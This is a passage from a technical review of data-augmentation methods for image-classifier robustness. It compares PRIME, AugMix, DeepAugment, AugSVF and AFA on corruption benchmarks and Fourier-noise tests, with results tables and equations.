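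The size of the drop is a poor way to rank methods, however, because a method with a large gain on ImageNet-C can lose more points. DeepAugment with AugMix lost as many points as Patch Gaussian but remained the most accurate on the new set.

The average also depends heavily on which corruptions the set includes. Without blue noise sample and the checkerboard, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian would be no better than ordinary training. Blue noise sample is conceptually similar to impulse noise, and Mintun and colleagues acknowledge that their distance measure may have failed for this corruption. They also point out that the four extra corruptions supplied with ImageNet-C for tuning resemble the test corruptions, so tuning on them would do little to reveal that a method works only on familiar distortions.

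### PRIME on the new corruptions

Modas and colleagues tested PRIME on ImageNet-C-bar, using networks trained on ImageNet-100 and on full ImageNet. On ImageNet-100, PRIME's gain over ordinary training falls from 21.9 points on the familiar corruptions to 9.9 on the new ones. Its lead over AugMix falls from 10.9 points to 4.0, and its lead over DeepAugment from 3.9 to 1.2. On full ImageNet, its gain over ordinary training falls from 15.8 points to 9.6, and its lead over DeepAugment from 2.4 to 1.3.

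| Corruption | ImageNet-100, ordinary | ImageNet-100, DeepAugment | ImageNet-100, PRIME | ImageNet, ordinary | ImageNet, DeepAugment | ImageNet, PRIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue noise sample | 47.6 | 77.1 | 74.9 | 36.2 | 60.1 | 59.5 |
| Single-frequency waves | 34.9 | 64.5 | 66.9 | 19.0 | 45.6 | 41.9 |
| Concentric sine waves | 29.5 | 42.9 | 53.4 | 14.4 | 25.4 | 26.9 |
| Plasma noise | 34.6 | 43.4 | 48.6 | 24.3 | 26.5 | 36.4 |
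| Perlin noise | 72.1 | 78.0 | 76.8 | 61.6 | 68.4 | 66.5 |
| Brown noise | 71.3 | 76.6 | 74.3 | 57.8 | 61.1 | 61.4 |
| Caustic refraction | 70.1 | 72.6 | 73.2 | 54.1 | 57.7 | 60.1 |
| Inverse sparkles | 45.7 | 44.3 | 47.5 | 20.9 | 24.4 | 28.3 |
| Sparkles | 78.4 | 77.8 | 75.5 | 65.2 | 66.8 | 66.5 |
| Checkerboard | 66.4 | 60.9 | 59.2 | 46.1 | 46.8 | 48.1 |
| Average | 55.1 | 63.8 | 65.0 | 40.0 | 48.3 | 49.6 |

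On ImageNet-100, nearly all of PRIME's gain comes from blue noise sample, plasma noise, and the two kinds of wave. On the other six corruptions, PRIME beats ordinary training by an average of only 0.4 points. The gain is more widespread on full ImageNet, where it averages 4.2 points on the same six.

PRIME does worse than ordinary training on two of the ImageNet-100 corruptions. Accuracy falls from 78.4% to 75.5% on sparkles and from 66.4% to 59.2% on checkerboard. The drop on sparkles is close to the 2.1 points PRIME loses on clean images, so it may have little to do with the sparkles themselves.

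The checkerboard loss may instead arise because PRIME's warps keep the border fixed and so leave no blank areas in the training images. Mintun and colleagues suggest that AutoAugment does well on this corruption because its geometric operations create such areas. AugMix's rotations and shifts also create them, and AugMix gains 3 points on the checkerboard. But PRIME gains 2 points on the same corruption on full ImageNet, so the weakness is not inevitable.

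These results suggest that PRIME's robustness is partly general. Much of the apparent decline in its gain on new corruptions comes from noise, where its gain on ImageNet-C is exceptionally large. Without ImageNet-C's three noise corruptions and the similar blue noise sample, PRIME gains 14.1 points on the familiar corruptions of ImageNet-100 and 8.0 on the new ones. The corresponding gains on full ImageNet are 11.2 and 8.1. PRIME therefore keeps more than half of its gain when tested on corruptions that Mintun and colleagues chose to differ from those in ImageNet-C.

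Part of PRIME's remaining gain on ImageNet-C-bar probably comes from resemblance between its training images and the test corruptions. The gains are smaller than on ImageNet-C, and they are largest on grain and fine waves, where PRIME's changes to fine detail are most relevant. Although ImageNet-C-bar is far from ImageNet-C, it may still be close to PRIME's training images. Caustic refraction, for example, bends the picture, as PRIME's warps do. Neither paper measured the minimal sample distance from PRIME to each of the ten corruptions, which would show whether PRIME's gains follow resemblance here too.

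PRIME's lead over DeepAugment comes almost entirely from concentric sine waves on ImageNet-100 and from plasma noise on full ImageNet. Without that one corruption, the lead is 0.2 points on ImageNet-100 and 0.3 on full ImageNet. The two methods are best regarded as about equal on this set of corruptions, especially as the JSD loss probably helped PRIME on ImageNet-100.

Modas and colleagues tested methods individually but not in combination on ImageNet-C-bar, so it is unclear whether DeepAugment works better there with PRIME than with AugMix. They also didn't test PRIME on the CIFAR versions of the benchmark, which Siedel and colleagues still used in 2025.

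The networks that Vaish and colleagues trained from scratch show a similar pattern. PRIME improves accuracy on ImageNet-C-bar by 7.2 points for the ResNet-18, 6.5 for the ResNet-50 and 4.2 for the CCT, compared with 10 to 11 points on ImageNet-C. Its lead over other methods shrinks more. On the ResNet-50, it falls from 5.8 points to 1.8 over AugMix and from 6.3 to 0.5 over APR-SP. On the CCT, PRIME is only 0.4 points ahead of TrivialAugment on ImageNet-C-bar and 3.5 points behind it on clean images. For that network, TrivialAugment looks like the better choice unless the expected corruptions resemble those in ImageNet-C.

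### Paintings, depth and new photographs

Other test sets change more than image quality. Stylized ImageNet replaces the texture of each test photograph with that of a painting but keeps the overall shapes. ImageNet-R contains paintings, embroidery and other artistic renditions of ImageNet objects.

On the stylized version of ImageNet-100, Modas and colleagues report 33.1% accuracy for PRIME, against 29.9% for DeepAugment, 28.0% for AugMix and 18.8% for ordinary training. This suggests that PRIME makes a network less dependent on local texture. Accuracy is lower on the stylized version of full ImageNet, where their fine-tuned PRIME network reaches 14.0%, against 14.2% for DeepAugment and 7.4% for ordinary training. On ImageNet-R, PRIME and DeepAugment both score 42.2%, against 41.0% for AugMix and 36.2% for ordinary training.

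Vaish and colleagues add two other tests. 3D Common Corruptions account for the depth of the scene, so fog, for example, can thicken with distance. ImageNet-v2 contains new photographs of the same categories, without added corruption. Each cell in the table gives the accuracy of ordinary training, then that of PRIME, with both models trained from scratch.

| Test set | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | CCT |
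|---|---|---|---|
| 3D Common Corruptions | 34.9 / 42.4 | 41.2 / 47.2 | 43.4 / 50.7 |
| ImageNet-R | 33.1 / 36.9 | 36.2 / 38.5 | 35.6 / 39.2 |
| ImageNet-v2 | 64.3 / 61.4 | 70.8 / 67.8 | 71.2 / 68.7 |

PRIME gains 6.0 to 7.5 points on the 3D corruptions and scores highest on all three networks among the methods compared without AFA. Many of these corruptions are more realistic forms of familiar effects such as fog and blur, so the results are good evidence that PRIME's gains don't depend on the exact formulas in ImageNet-C, but weaker evidence that they extend to unfamiliar kinds of damage.

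The gain on ImageNet-R depends on how the network was trained. It is 6.0 points for the fine-tuned ResNet-50 and 2.3 for the one trained from scratch, although the ordinary network scores 36.2% in both studies. The result for AugMix changes even more, from a gain of 4.8 points in the published model to a loss of 3.2 in the retrained one.

PRIME lowers accuracy on ImageNet-v2 by 2.5 to 3.0 points, about as much as on the original clean test images, so robustness to corruption evidently doesn't help with ordinary new photographs.

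### Real damage and other kinds of image

All the corruptions discussed so far are generated by software, whereas a photograph taken in the rain may be affected by a wet lens, reflections and poor light at the same time. Earlier studies disagree about whether robustness to artificial corruption carries over to real images. Mintun and colleagues suggest that it does when the real corruption resembles the artificial kind, which could explain why studies using different test sets reached different conclusions. Modas and colleagues cite one favorable case from the paper that introduced DeepAugment, where gains on artificial blur extended to real blurry photographs.

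Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct recent test in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* They studied semantic segmentation, in which a network labels every pixel of an image as road, car, sky and so on. They took networks trained on Cityscapes, a set of street photographs taken in ordinary weather, and tested them on Cityscapes images altered with the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions at the middle severity. They also tested them on ACDC, a set of real photographs of similar streets at night and in fog, rain and snow.

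Average scores on the two tests had a correlation of 0.759, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. Individual conditions varied widely.

| Artificial corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Artificial frost predicted performance in real fog better than artificial fog did. The poor result for night is unsurprising because the brightness corruption makes pictures lighter. Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that artificial corruptions are a reliable substitute for real ones on average, but not for every condition.

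This is encouraging for benchmarks like ImageNet-C, but it is weak evidence about PRIME. The experiment compared different network designs, and a better design may score higher on every test, including clean images. The correlations don't adjust for this, and they don't show that an augmentation that adds ten points on artificial corruptions would help at all in real fog. To find out, researchers would need to train the same network with and without PRIME and test both versions on images with real corruptions.

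Such comparisons are difficult partly because the two kinds of benchmark have developed separately. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026) notes that studies of real camera failures usually lack categories and severity scales that match those of artificial corruptions. Researchers also seldom train segmentation networks with methods such as AugMix, according to *Adaptive Sensitivity Analysis for Robust Augmentation against Natural Corruptions in Image Segmentation* (2024).

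*Benchmarking Semantic Segmentation Models via Appearance and Geometry Attribute Editing* (2026) tested several augmentation methods for segmentation, including AugMix, on images with edited appearance. All of them improved accuracy on images like those in training, but none improved robustness to the changes in appearance. PRIME's wider range of color and texture changes might do better, but its success on ImageNet doesn't show that it would.

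Modas and colleagues recommend PRIME for fields with little data, such as medical imaging, but they tested it only on everyday images. A limited search found no test of PRIME on medical scans, satellite images or segmentation. The recommendation is reasonable in one respect, since PRIME needs no extra images or pretrained networks to create its distortions. But they chose the strength of those distortions by checking that everyday objects stayed recognizable. A warp that leaves a lighthouse recognizable could change the outline of a tumor, and a color map could erase a faint difference in brightness that a diagnosis depends on. Anyone using PRIME on medical scans would need to choose new strengths with help from someone who can read the scans.

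## What does noise of a single frequency reveal, and does training on it help?

Fourier-basis noise is a single regular wave, which appears as light and dark stripes across the image, so it can test a network on one frequency at a time. Corruptions such as fog and JPEG compression change many frequencies at once, so accuracy on them doesn't show which frequencies a network depends on. Researchers first used Fourier-basis noise to test networks and later to train them.

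### From one wave to a map of errors

In an image $n$ pixels wide and high, the wave that Soklaski and colleagues use has the following value at pixel $(x, y)$:

$$U(x,y) = A\cos\left(\frac{2\pi(k_x x + k_y y)}{n} - \phi\right)$$

$k_x$ and $k_y$ are the numbers of cycles across the picture horizontally and vertically, so $k_x = 3$ and $k_y = 0$ give three light and three dark vertical stripes. The phase $\phi$ shifts the stripes sideways, and $A$ sets their strength.

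Researchers usually state the strength as a norm, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values. For nearly all waves this equals $nA/\sqrt{2}$. A wave of norm 4 on a 32-pixel-wide CIFAR image has $A = 0.18$, or 45 of the 255 grey levels. A wave of norm 15.7 on a 224-pixel-wide ImageNet image has an amplitude of only 25 levels, because the norm sums over many more pixels.

Yin and colleagues turn a network's errors under these waves into a Fourier heat map in four steps:

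1. They choose one wave and scale it to a fixed norm.
2. They add it to each test image or subtract it, choosing the sign at random for each color channel.
3. They measure the network's error on the altered images and plot it as a colored point at $(k_x, k_y)$, with the lowest frequencies in the middle.
4. They repeat this for every other wave.

A CIFAR heat map has 32 × 32 = 1,024 points, and each one is the average error over 1,000 test images. About half of the points are duplicates, since reversing the signs of both $k_x$ and $k_y$ gives the same set of stripes. For ImageNet, Yin and colleagues used the whole validation set but mostly mapped only the central 63 × 63 points, which cover waves of up to 31 cycles in each direction, out of a possible 112.

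On both datasets, a network trained in the ordinary way was highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. Some waves of norm 15.7 reduced ImageNet accuracy below 30%, and some of norm 24 reduced it below 10%, although people can still recognize the subject through the stripes. An attacker could use such a wave without knowing anything about the network.

Training with Gaussian noise made the networks much more robust to high-frequency waves but slightly less robust to the lowest frequencies. Adversarial training had the same effect on CIFAR-10. Yin and colleagues also tested noise restricted to waves of at most one cycle in each direction. The ordinary network made fewer than half as many errors on this noise as either the network trained with Gaussian noise or the adversarially trained one.

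Their results on CIFAR-10-C show a similar trade-off. The table gives accuracy in percent. A filter in front of the low-pass network removes waves of more than seven cycles in either direction.

| Corruption | Ordinary | Gaussian noise | Low-pass filter | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shot noise | 67.7 | 92.3 | 74.5 | 78.3 |
| Glass blur | 56.8 | 80.5 | 87.7 | 76.2 |
| Fog | 90.0 | 71.9 | 81.9 | 94.6 |
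| Contrast | 82.3 | 57.0 | 69.2 | 95.3 |
| Average of all 15 | 77.3 | 82.9 | 83.0 | 86.1 |

The low-pass filter forces the network to rely on low frequencies and gives the same pattern of results as Gaussian-noise training. This supports the view that training with noise teaches a network to ignore fine detail. The trade-off isn't inevitable, since AutoAugment without its brightness and contrast operations improved accuracy on all four corruptions.

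Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, measured sensitivity differently, by calculating how much a small change at each frequency would alter the network's loss. Ordinary networks were most sensitive to high frequencies on CIFAR-10, low frequencies on SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and generally middle frequencies on ImageNet. Sensitivity also varied with the network's design. A heat map therefore describes one network on one dataset, and conclusions from CIFAR may not apply to larger photographs.

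Their experiments on 25 ImageNet classes also confirm that training with Gaussian noise can lower accuracy on some corruptions. Accuracy fell from 44.6% to 35.0% on fog and from 40.9% to 27.1% on contrast. It also fell from 59.2% to 38.8% on defocus blur, where Yin and colleagues had found a small gain on ImageNet.

Heat maps can also miss weaknesses, depending on how the wave is added to the three color channels. The stripes are grey if the wave has the same sign in all three channels, and colored otherwise. When the signs are random, all three match only a quarter of the time. Soklaski and colleagues found that grey stripes tend to do more damage at high frequencies, and randomly signed ones at low and middle frequencies. A network trained with AugMix on CIFAR-10 looked fairly robust when tested with random signs, but its error reached about 80% under some high-frequency grey stripes of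 norm 2.

Researchers still use these tests. *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) ran a similar test on two models that process both images and text, using noise limited to a band of frequencies. Noise did the most harm at the frequencies the models were most sensitive to. *Sparsity-Adaptive Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2026) used heat maps to compare networks with most of their weights removed. Its method did better on both the CIFAR-10 maps and corrupted ImageNet-100 images, but the paper leaves the question of whether these results are connected for future work.

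### The fog-noise experiment

Heat maps suggest a simple remedy, which is to train a network on noise at the frequencies where it is weak. Yin and colleagues tried this for fog. They measured how strongly fog changes each wave in CIFAR-10 images on average, and then created "fog noise" by adding all the waves together with random strengths:

$$\text{fog noise} = \sum_{i,j} c_{i,j}\,U_{i,j}, \qquad c_{i,j} \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma_{i,j}^2)$$

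Each $U_{i,j}$ is a wave of norm 1, and $\sigma_{i,j}$ matches the typical size of the change fog makes to that wave. Fog noise therefore has the same average strength as fog at every frequency. Yin and colleagues trained a network on images with this noise and tested it on the benchmark's fog images.

| Fog severity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 96.1 | 94.8 | 94.0 | 90.7 | 74.3 |
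| Training with fog noise | 90.9 | 87.3 | 81.2 | 71.8 | 46.3 |

Training with fog noise lowered accuracy at every severity, from 74.3% to 46.3% at the highest. Average accuracy over the five severities was 75.5%, not much better than the 71.9% of the network trained with Gaussian noise, which has a very different spectrum from fog. Yet the fog-noise network's heat map showed that it had become more robust to low-frequency waves, where most of fog's strength lies.

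Yin and colleagues don't report the network's accuracy on clean images. The network lost about five points in the mildest fog, so some of the loss may reflect a general drop in accuracy. But the loss grew to 28 points in the heaviest fog, which a general drop would not easily explain.

The failure is probably due to how much an average spectrum leaves out of what fog does to a picture. The spectrum records how strong each wave is, but not how the waves line up with one another or with the original image. Fog lightens a scene and fades the objects in it, whereas fog noise adds blotches without fading the objects, and it darkens images as often as it lightens them because its coefficients are centered on zero.

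Fog also affects fine detail. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) remeasured fog's spectrum on a logarithmic scale and found changes at higher frequencies that are invisible on the original chart. Fog noise matches the average size of these changes too, but it adds faint random detail instead of fading the detail already in the image.

Yin and colleagues suggest another reason. Photographs are strongest at low frequencies, so a network can learn to ignore high-frequency information much more easily than low-frequency information. Fog noise may obscure the patterns the network most needs to learn.

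Krishnamachari and colleagues also found evidence against a simple link between frequency and robustness. They added a training penalty that made networks mostly sensitive to low frequencies. With the stronger of two penalties, the network scored slightly higher than the ordinary network on fog (46.7% against 44.6%) and clearly higher on contrast (46.6% against 40.9%). If the link were simple, it should have scored lower on both, because they mainly disturb low frequencies. The test was small, with 25 classes and one corruption severity.

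The fog-noise experiment shows that training on a corruption's frequencies does not always make a network more robust to that corruption. Fog noise has the same frequencies as fog in the same average proportions, yet training on it made the network worse at recognizing foggy images. The experiment tested only one corruption on one small dataset, and frequency better explains results for high-frequency corruptions. Training on images that cover many frequencies may still help, but only tests on the corruptions themselves can show this.

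### Adding waves to AugMix

Soklaski and colleagues ran such a test by adding random waves to the set of nine operations that AugMix chains and blends. They call the result AugSVF, after its spatial, "vision" and Fourier operations. Each training wave had a norm between 1 and 2, which corresponds to an amplitude of 11 to 23 grey levels. High frequencies have many more distinct waves than low ones, so they weighted the choice to make every frequency equally likely.

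They trained a Wide ResNet with each set of operations, using the JSD loss. The table shows the percentage of images misclassified, averaged over four runs.

| Operations | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.7 | 27.0 | 25.5 | 53.6 |
| Waves only | 6.3 | 18.1 | 27.8 | 46.4 |
| Five spatial operations | 5.6 | 15.2 | 26.7 | 42.0 |
| Spatial operations and waves | 5.9 | 11.6 | 27.5 | 38.6 |
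| All nine AugMix operations | 5.1 | 10.9 | 24.2 | 36.3 |
| AugMix operations and waves (AugSVF) | 5.2 | 9.9 | 24.9 | 34.8 |

Adding waves to AugMix reduced its error from 10.9% to 9.9% on CIFAR-10-C and from 36.3% to 34.8% on CIFAR-100-C. When AugMix had only its spatial operations, waves reduced the error by much more, 3.6 and 3.4 points. AugMix's other four operations, which change pixel values, evidently provide much of the same benefit. On clean CIFAR-100 images, adding waves to the full set of operations raised the error by 0.7 points.

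Waves alone are a poor substitute for a varied set of operations, leaving an error of 18.1% on CIFAR-10-C, compared with 10.9% for AugMix. Tsiligkaridis and Tsiligkaridis (2021), in *Diverse Gaussian Noise Consistency Regularization for Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration*, describe Fourier-based augmentations as nearly as effective as AugMix, which is fair for waves combined with spatial operations but not for waves alone.

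AugSVF also improved calibration, which is how well a network's confidence matches its accuracy. The root-mean-square calibration error, which measures the typical gap between the two, fell from 7.6 to 6.7 percentage points on CIFAR-10-C and from 13.8 to 12.1 on CIFAR-100-C.

The largest improvement was against the waves themselves. The next table gives the mean error on CIFAR-10 over all waves of a given norm, followed by the error for the most damaging wave. Random guessing would give an error of 90%.

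| Norm of the wave | Ordinary | AugMix | AugSVF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 / 83 | 12 / 38 | 6 / 8 |
| 2 | 46 / 88 | 28 / 83 | 9 / 15 |
| 3 | 60 / 90 | 42 / 89 | 13 / 27 |
| 4 | 68 / 90 | 53 / 90 | 19 / 44 |

At norm 2, AugSVF reduced the mean error from 28% to 9% and the worst error from 83% to 15%. It also did well at norms 3 and 4, although its training waves had norms of at most 2. The test waves had a phase left out of training, so the network's robustness was not limited to the exact waves it trained on.

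This gain of 19 points against waves came with only one point on CIFAR-10-C. Robustness to waves therefore poorly predicts how much a model improves on common corruptions. The gains also varied by type of corruption. For the most severe corruptions in CIFAR-100-C, AugSVF improved accuracy by more than ten points on several kinds of noise and digital damage, but it did worse on contrast and impulse noise.

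Soklaski and colleagues mention these two losses in their results, yet conclude that training on waves does not reduce robustness. Frequency does not easily explain the losses, because AugSVF trains on both the low frequencies that contrast mainly affects and the high ones where impulse noise has much of its strength. Soklaski and colleagues ask whether robustness to waves in some range of frequencies reliably predicts robustness to corruptions made up of those waves. The fog-noise experiment is one example in which it does not.

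### Rescaling frequencies or adding them

*Certified Adversarial Defenses Meet Out-of-Distribution Corruptions* (Sun, Mehra and colleagues, 2021) introduced FourierMix, which changes the waves already in an image. It multiplies the strength of each wave by a random factor and shifts its phase by a random amount. At the strongest CIFAR setting, the factor lies between 0.4 and 1.6 and the shift is at most an eighth of a cycle. FourierMix then blends the results with geometrically altered copies and the original, much as AugMix does.

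Sun and colleagues designed FourierMix for certified defenses, which guarantee that a network's answer stays the same under any change to an image whose norm is below a certified radius. These defenses rely on training with Gaussian noise, and Sun and colleagues found them weak against low-frequency corruptions such as fog. On CIFAR-10-C, the average certified radius was 0.363 with Gaussian noise alone, 0.385 with AugMix added and 0.388 with FourierMix added. A new consistency loss raised the last two to 0.437 and 0.460. But Gaussian noise with the JSD loss and no other augmentation reached 0.439, so consistency training contributed much more than the changes to the spectrum. Sun and colleagues compared the methods by certified radius, not ordinary accuracy, so we can't tell from their results whether FourierMix would outperform AugMix or AugSVF on the usual benchmarks.

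PRIME's random filters also rescale what is already in the image. If $\hat{x}(k)$ is the strength and phase of wave $k$ in the image, written as one complex number, a filter and an added wave change it as follows:

$$\text{filter: } \hat{x}(k) \to \big(1 + \hat{\omega}'(k)\big)\,\hat{x}(k) \qquad\qquad \text{added wave: } \hat{x}(k) \to \hat{x}(k) + a$$

Here $\hat{\omega}'(k)$ describes the filter's random part at that frequency, and $a$ gives the added wave's strength and phase. The filter changes all frequencies together, while the wave changes only one unless it pushes pixel values past black or white.

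Suppose a photograph contains a low-frequency wave of amplitude 0.20 and a high-frequency wave of amplitude 0.001. A filter that triples both raises them to 0.60 and 0.003, so the high-frequency wave is still fainter than one grey level and remains invisible. Adding an aligned wave of amplitude 0.05 to each instead raises them to 0.25 and 0.051. The low-frequency wave grows by a quarter, while the high-frequency wave becomes 51 times stronger and covers the picture with fine stripes.

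An added wave puts stripes across a uniform sky, whereas a filter can only lighten or darken it. PRIME's color maps can create frequencies that the photograph lacks, but not in a uniform area. PRIME has no transformation that adds a pattern independent of the image's content, because Modas and colleagues left out additive noise. Vaish and colleagues argue that ordinary visual augmentations change many frequencies at once in ways that are hard to control, and they propose waves as a complement.

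However, a filter can weaken or remove a frequency, as blur does, while a randomly placed wave mostly covers the original detail without removing it. Lowering contrast also weakens the image's detail, because it shrinks every wave in the image by the same factor and leaves only the average brightness unchanged. This may be why training on waves didn't help AugSVF with contrast. The waves also replaced some of the operations in AugMix's chains that change contrast.

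## Does Fourier-basis noise add anything to PRIME?

Networks trained with PRIME usually become more accurate on both clean and corrupted images when they also train on Fourier-basis noise. Vaish and colleagues found this with Auxiliary Fourier-basis Augmentation (AFA), which adds random waves to a second copy of each training image. It is less clear that the waves themselves cause the improvement, because the second copy also doubles the number of images the network processes.

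### How AFA works

AFA starts from a training photograph after the usual random cropping and mirroring. It treats the red, green and blue channels separately, and for each one it does the following:

1. It draws a frequency $f$ uniformly between 1 and the image's width in pixels, and a direction $\omega$ uniformly between 0 and 180 degrees.
2. It builds the wave $A_{f,\omega}$ with that frequency and direction, scaled to a norm of 1.
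3. It draws a strength $\sigma$ from an exponential distribution, in which larger values are steadily rarer.
4. It multiplies the wave by the strength, adds it to the channel and clips the result to the range from 0 to 1.

In symbols, channel $c$ of the new image is

$$x^a_c = \text{clip}_{[0,1]}\big(x_c + \sigma_c\,A_{f_c,\omega_c}\big)$$

On a 224×224 image, a wave of norm 1 has an amplitude of $\sqrt{2}/224$, or about 0.0063. At a strength of 10, it shifts a pixel by at most 0.063, or 16 of the 255 grey levels. The example ImageNet settings in the method's code repository, nis-research's *Auxiliary Fourier Augmentation*, use 10 as the average strength. Half of the sampled strengths are below 7, which shifts a pixel by at most 11 levels. About one in twenty is above 30, where the maximum shift is more than 48 levels. Most of the images therefore have faint colored stripes, and their subjects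 remain easy to recognize.

On a 32-pixel-wide CIFAR image, the same strength of 10 shifts a pixel by up to 113 levels, about five times as much as the strongest training waves in AugSVF. Vaish and colleagues varied the average strength on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet. Values from 10 to 15 improved robustness most, though the choice made little difference overall.

The frequency range needs care in a reimplementation, because $f$ goes up to 224 but a row of 224 pixels can show at most 112 cycles. If $f$ counts cycles across the picture, a horizontal wave of 200 cycles produces the same stripes as one of 24, so some waves with a high $f$ appear as low-frequency waves.

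When AFA is combined with PRIME, the network trains on two versions of each photograph, one altered by PRIME and the other with waves added but no PRIME transformations. Both versions use the same convolution weights but pass through separate batch-normalization layers, an arrangement taken from AugMax. Suppose an internal signal that responds to stripes averages 0.2 on PRIME's images and 1.0 on the images with waves. A single normalization layer given both in equal numbers would subtract 0.6, leaving neither group centered at zero. Separate layers subtract 0.2 and 1.0, which centers both. At test time the network uses only the normalization layers for PRIME's images.

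The training loss is the average of two ordinary classification losses,

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[L_{CE}(\hat{y}, y) + L_{CE}(y^a, y)\big]$$

where $y$ is the true label, $\hat{y}$ the prediction for the PRIME image and $y^a$ the prediction for the image with waves. If the network gives the right category a probability of 0.8 on the first and 0.5 on the second, the losses are 0.22 and 0.69, and their average is 0.46. Unlike the JSD loss, this one doesn't compare the two predictions with each other. Each simply has to match the label.

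### Results with and without PRIME

Each cell shows clean accuracy, then ImageNet-C accuracy, for networks that Vaish and colleagues trained from scratch without the JSD loss.

| Training | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | CCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 68.9 / 32.9 | 75.6 / 39.2 | 76.4 / 43.9 |
| AFA | 68.2 / 35.9 | 76.5 / 46.2 | 76.9 / 51.9 |
| AugMix and AFA | 68.1 / 41.1 | 76.6 / 49.1 | 77.4 / 56.5 |
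| TrivialAugment and AFA | 67.8 / 41.4 | 76.6 / 50.3 | 76.9 / 56.0 |
| PRIME | 66.0 / 43.6 | 72.1 / 49.2 | 73.6 / 54.1 |
| PRIME and AFA | 67.2 / 47.2 | 74.5 / 53.9 | 76.6 / 58.7 |

Adding AFA to PRIME raises corruption accuracy by 4.7 points on the ResNet-50 and 4.6 on the CCT, the small transformer. It also restores 2.4 of the 3.5 points of clean accuracy that PRIME loses on the ResNet-50 in this setup, and all that it loses on the CCT. The combination has the highest corruption accuracy on all three networks.

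The benefits of PRIME and AFA partly overlap, however. AFA adds 7.0 points to ordinary training on the ResNet-50 and 8.0 on the CCT, much more than it adds to PRIME. On the ResNet-18, the two gains are similar, at 3.0 and 3.6 points. AFA also makes simpler augmentations competitive. On the ResNet-50, AugMix with AFA matches PRIME alone on corrupted images, and its clean accuracy is 4.5 points higher.

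On CIFAR, the gains from AFA and PRIME overlap almost completely. A ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10-C rises from 73.7% to 88.2% with AFA alone, 89.8% with PRIME alone and 90.6% with both. On CIFAR-100-C, adding AFA to PRIME raises the same network's accuracy from 66.2% to 68.5%. For the CCT on CIFAR-100-C, PRIME's corruption accuracy is 67.9% with or without AFA, and clean accuracy falls by 0.15 points when AFA is added. AFA adds 7.2 points to the CCT without PRIME, so PRIME already provides that benefit when the two are combined.

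Vaish and colleagues also tested the stability of predictions on ImageNet-P, a set of short image sequences in which a perturbation changes from frame to frame. The flip rate measures how often the predicted label changes, scaled so that AlexNet scores 100. Adding AFA to PRIME lowers the rate from 45.4 to 40.4 on the ResNet-50 and from 36.1 to 31.9 on the CCT.

AFA, which adds random waves to images, also does about as well as AugMax, which searches for difficult images. When both use AugMix and the JSD loss, their scores are within half a point of each other on the corrupted versions of all four datasets. AugMax needs about eight times the computation of ordinary training, while AFA without the JSD loss needs twice the computation of ordinary training.

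### What PRIME leaves uncovered

Vaish and colleagues used Fourier heat maps to see which frequencies caused errors in ResNet-18 and CCT models trained on ImageNet. The ordinary ResNet-18 made many errors under waves of low and middle-to-high frequency, and the networks trained with PRIME or TrivialAugment were still vulnerable in both ranges. Adding AFA reduced the errors, most clearly at middle-to-high frequencies.

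PRIME never adds a regular pattern to an image, so this weakness is unsurprising. The maps may understate it, because Vaish and colleagues drew a separate random strength for each color channel, so the stripes were almost never grey. Soklaski and colleagues found that grey stripes do more damage than colored ones at high frequencies.

But the improvement on the maps is weak evidence of robustness to common corruptions. As with AugSVF, a network trained on random waves should do better when tested on waves. AFA's gain on ImageNet-C is better evidence, because that benchmark contains no regular waves.

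Vaish and colleagues report that AFA's gains are largest on noise, including Gaussian, shot and impulse noise, and grow with the severity of the corruption. Modas and colleagues deliberately left additive noise out of PRIME, so AFA may help mainly by adding some. Waves are not among ImageNet-C's 15 corruptions, so training on them is within the benchmark's rules. But the published experiments don't compare AFA with a second branch that uses another permitted noise, such as uniform noise. If that branch did equally well, choosing one frequency at a time would be unnecessary.

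### What the separate branch contributes

Vaish and colleagues argue that images with waves need their own branch because they differ so much from other training images. They tested this on a ResNet-18 without PRIME. Each table cell again shows clean accuracy and corruption accuracy.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.2 / 73.7 | 78.3 / 48.3 | 61.6 / 23.9 | 68.9 / 32.9 |
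| Waves in the main branch | 92.4 / 83.3 | 72.3 / 58.7 | 59.0 / 28.9 | 66.7 / 33.3 |
| Waves in a separate branch | 94.7 / 88.2 | 77.9 / 62.5 | 62.5 / 33.4 | 68.2 / 35.9 |

The separate branch does better in every column. On CIFAR-10, it raises corruption accuracy from 83.3% to 88.2% and clean accuracy from 92.4% to 94.7%. On ImageNet, waves in the main branch barely improve corruption accuracy.

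The experiment changes more than the normalization, though. The network in the middle row trains only on images with waves, while the one in the bottom row also trains on ordinary images and processes twice as many images. The middle row's drop in clean accuracy may come from the lack of ordinary images rather than from shared normalization. A better test would send both kinds of image through the same normalization layers.

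The transformer, CCT, doesn't use batch normalization, so AFA gives it no separate layers, only the second image and the second loss term. It still gains 8.0 points on ImageNet-C from AFA alone, slightly more than the ResNet-50. Separate normalization may help ResNets, but AFA can evidently work without it. The CCT result also removes another doubt about the ResNets. Their layers borrowed from AugMax include instance normalization, which adjusts signals image by image and could affect robustness even without any waves.

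Vaish and colleagues did find that the two sets of layers learn different scales and offsets. The differences are largest near the start of a ResNet-50 and shrink deeper in the network, as one would expect if the early layers detect the stripes and the later ones learn to ignore them.

A second measurement suggests that AFA and PRIME overlap. Each method makes a ResNet-50's convolution weights smaller than ordinary training does, but adding AFA to PRIME doesn't seem to shrink them further. This is only weak evidence about robustness, because batch normalization cancels out the overall size of the weights in the layer before it.

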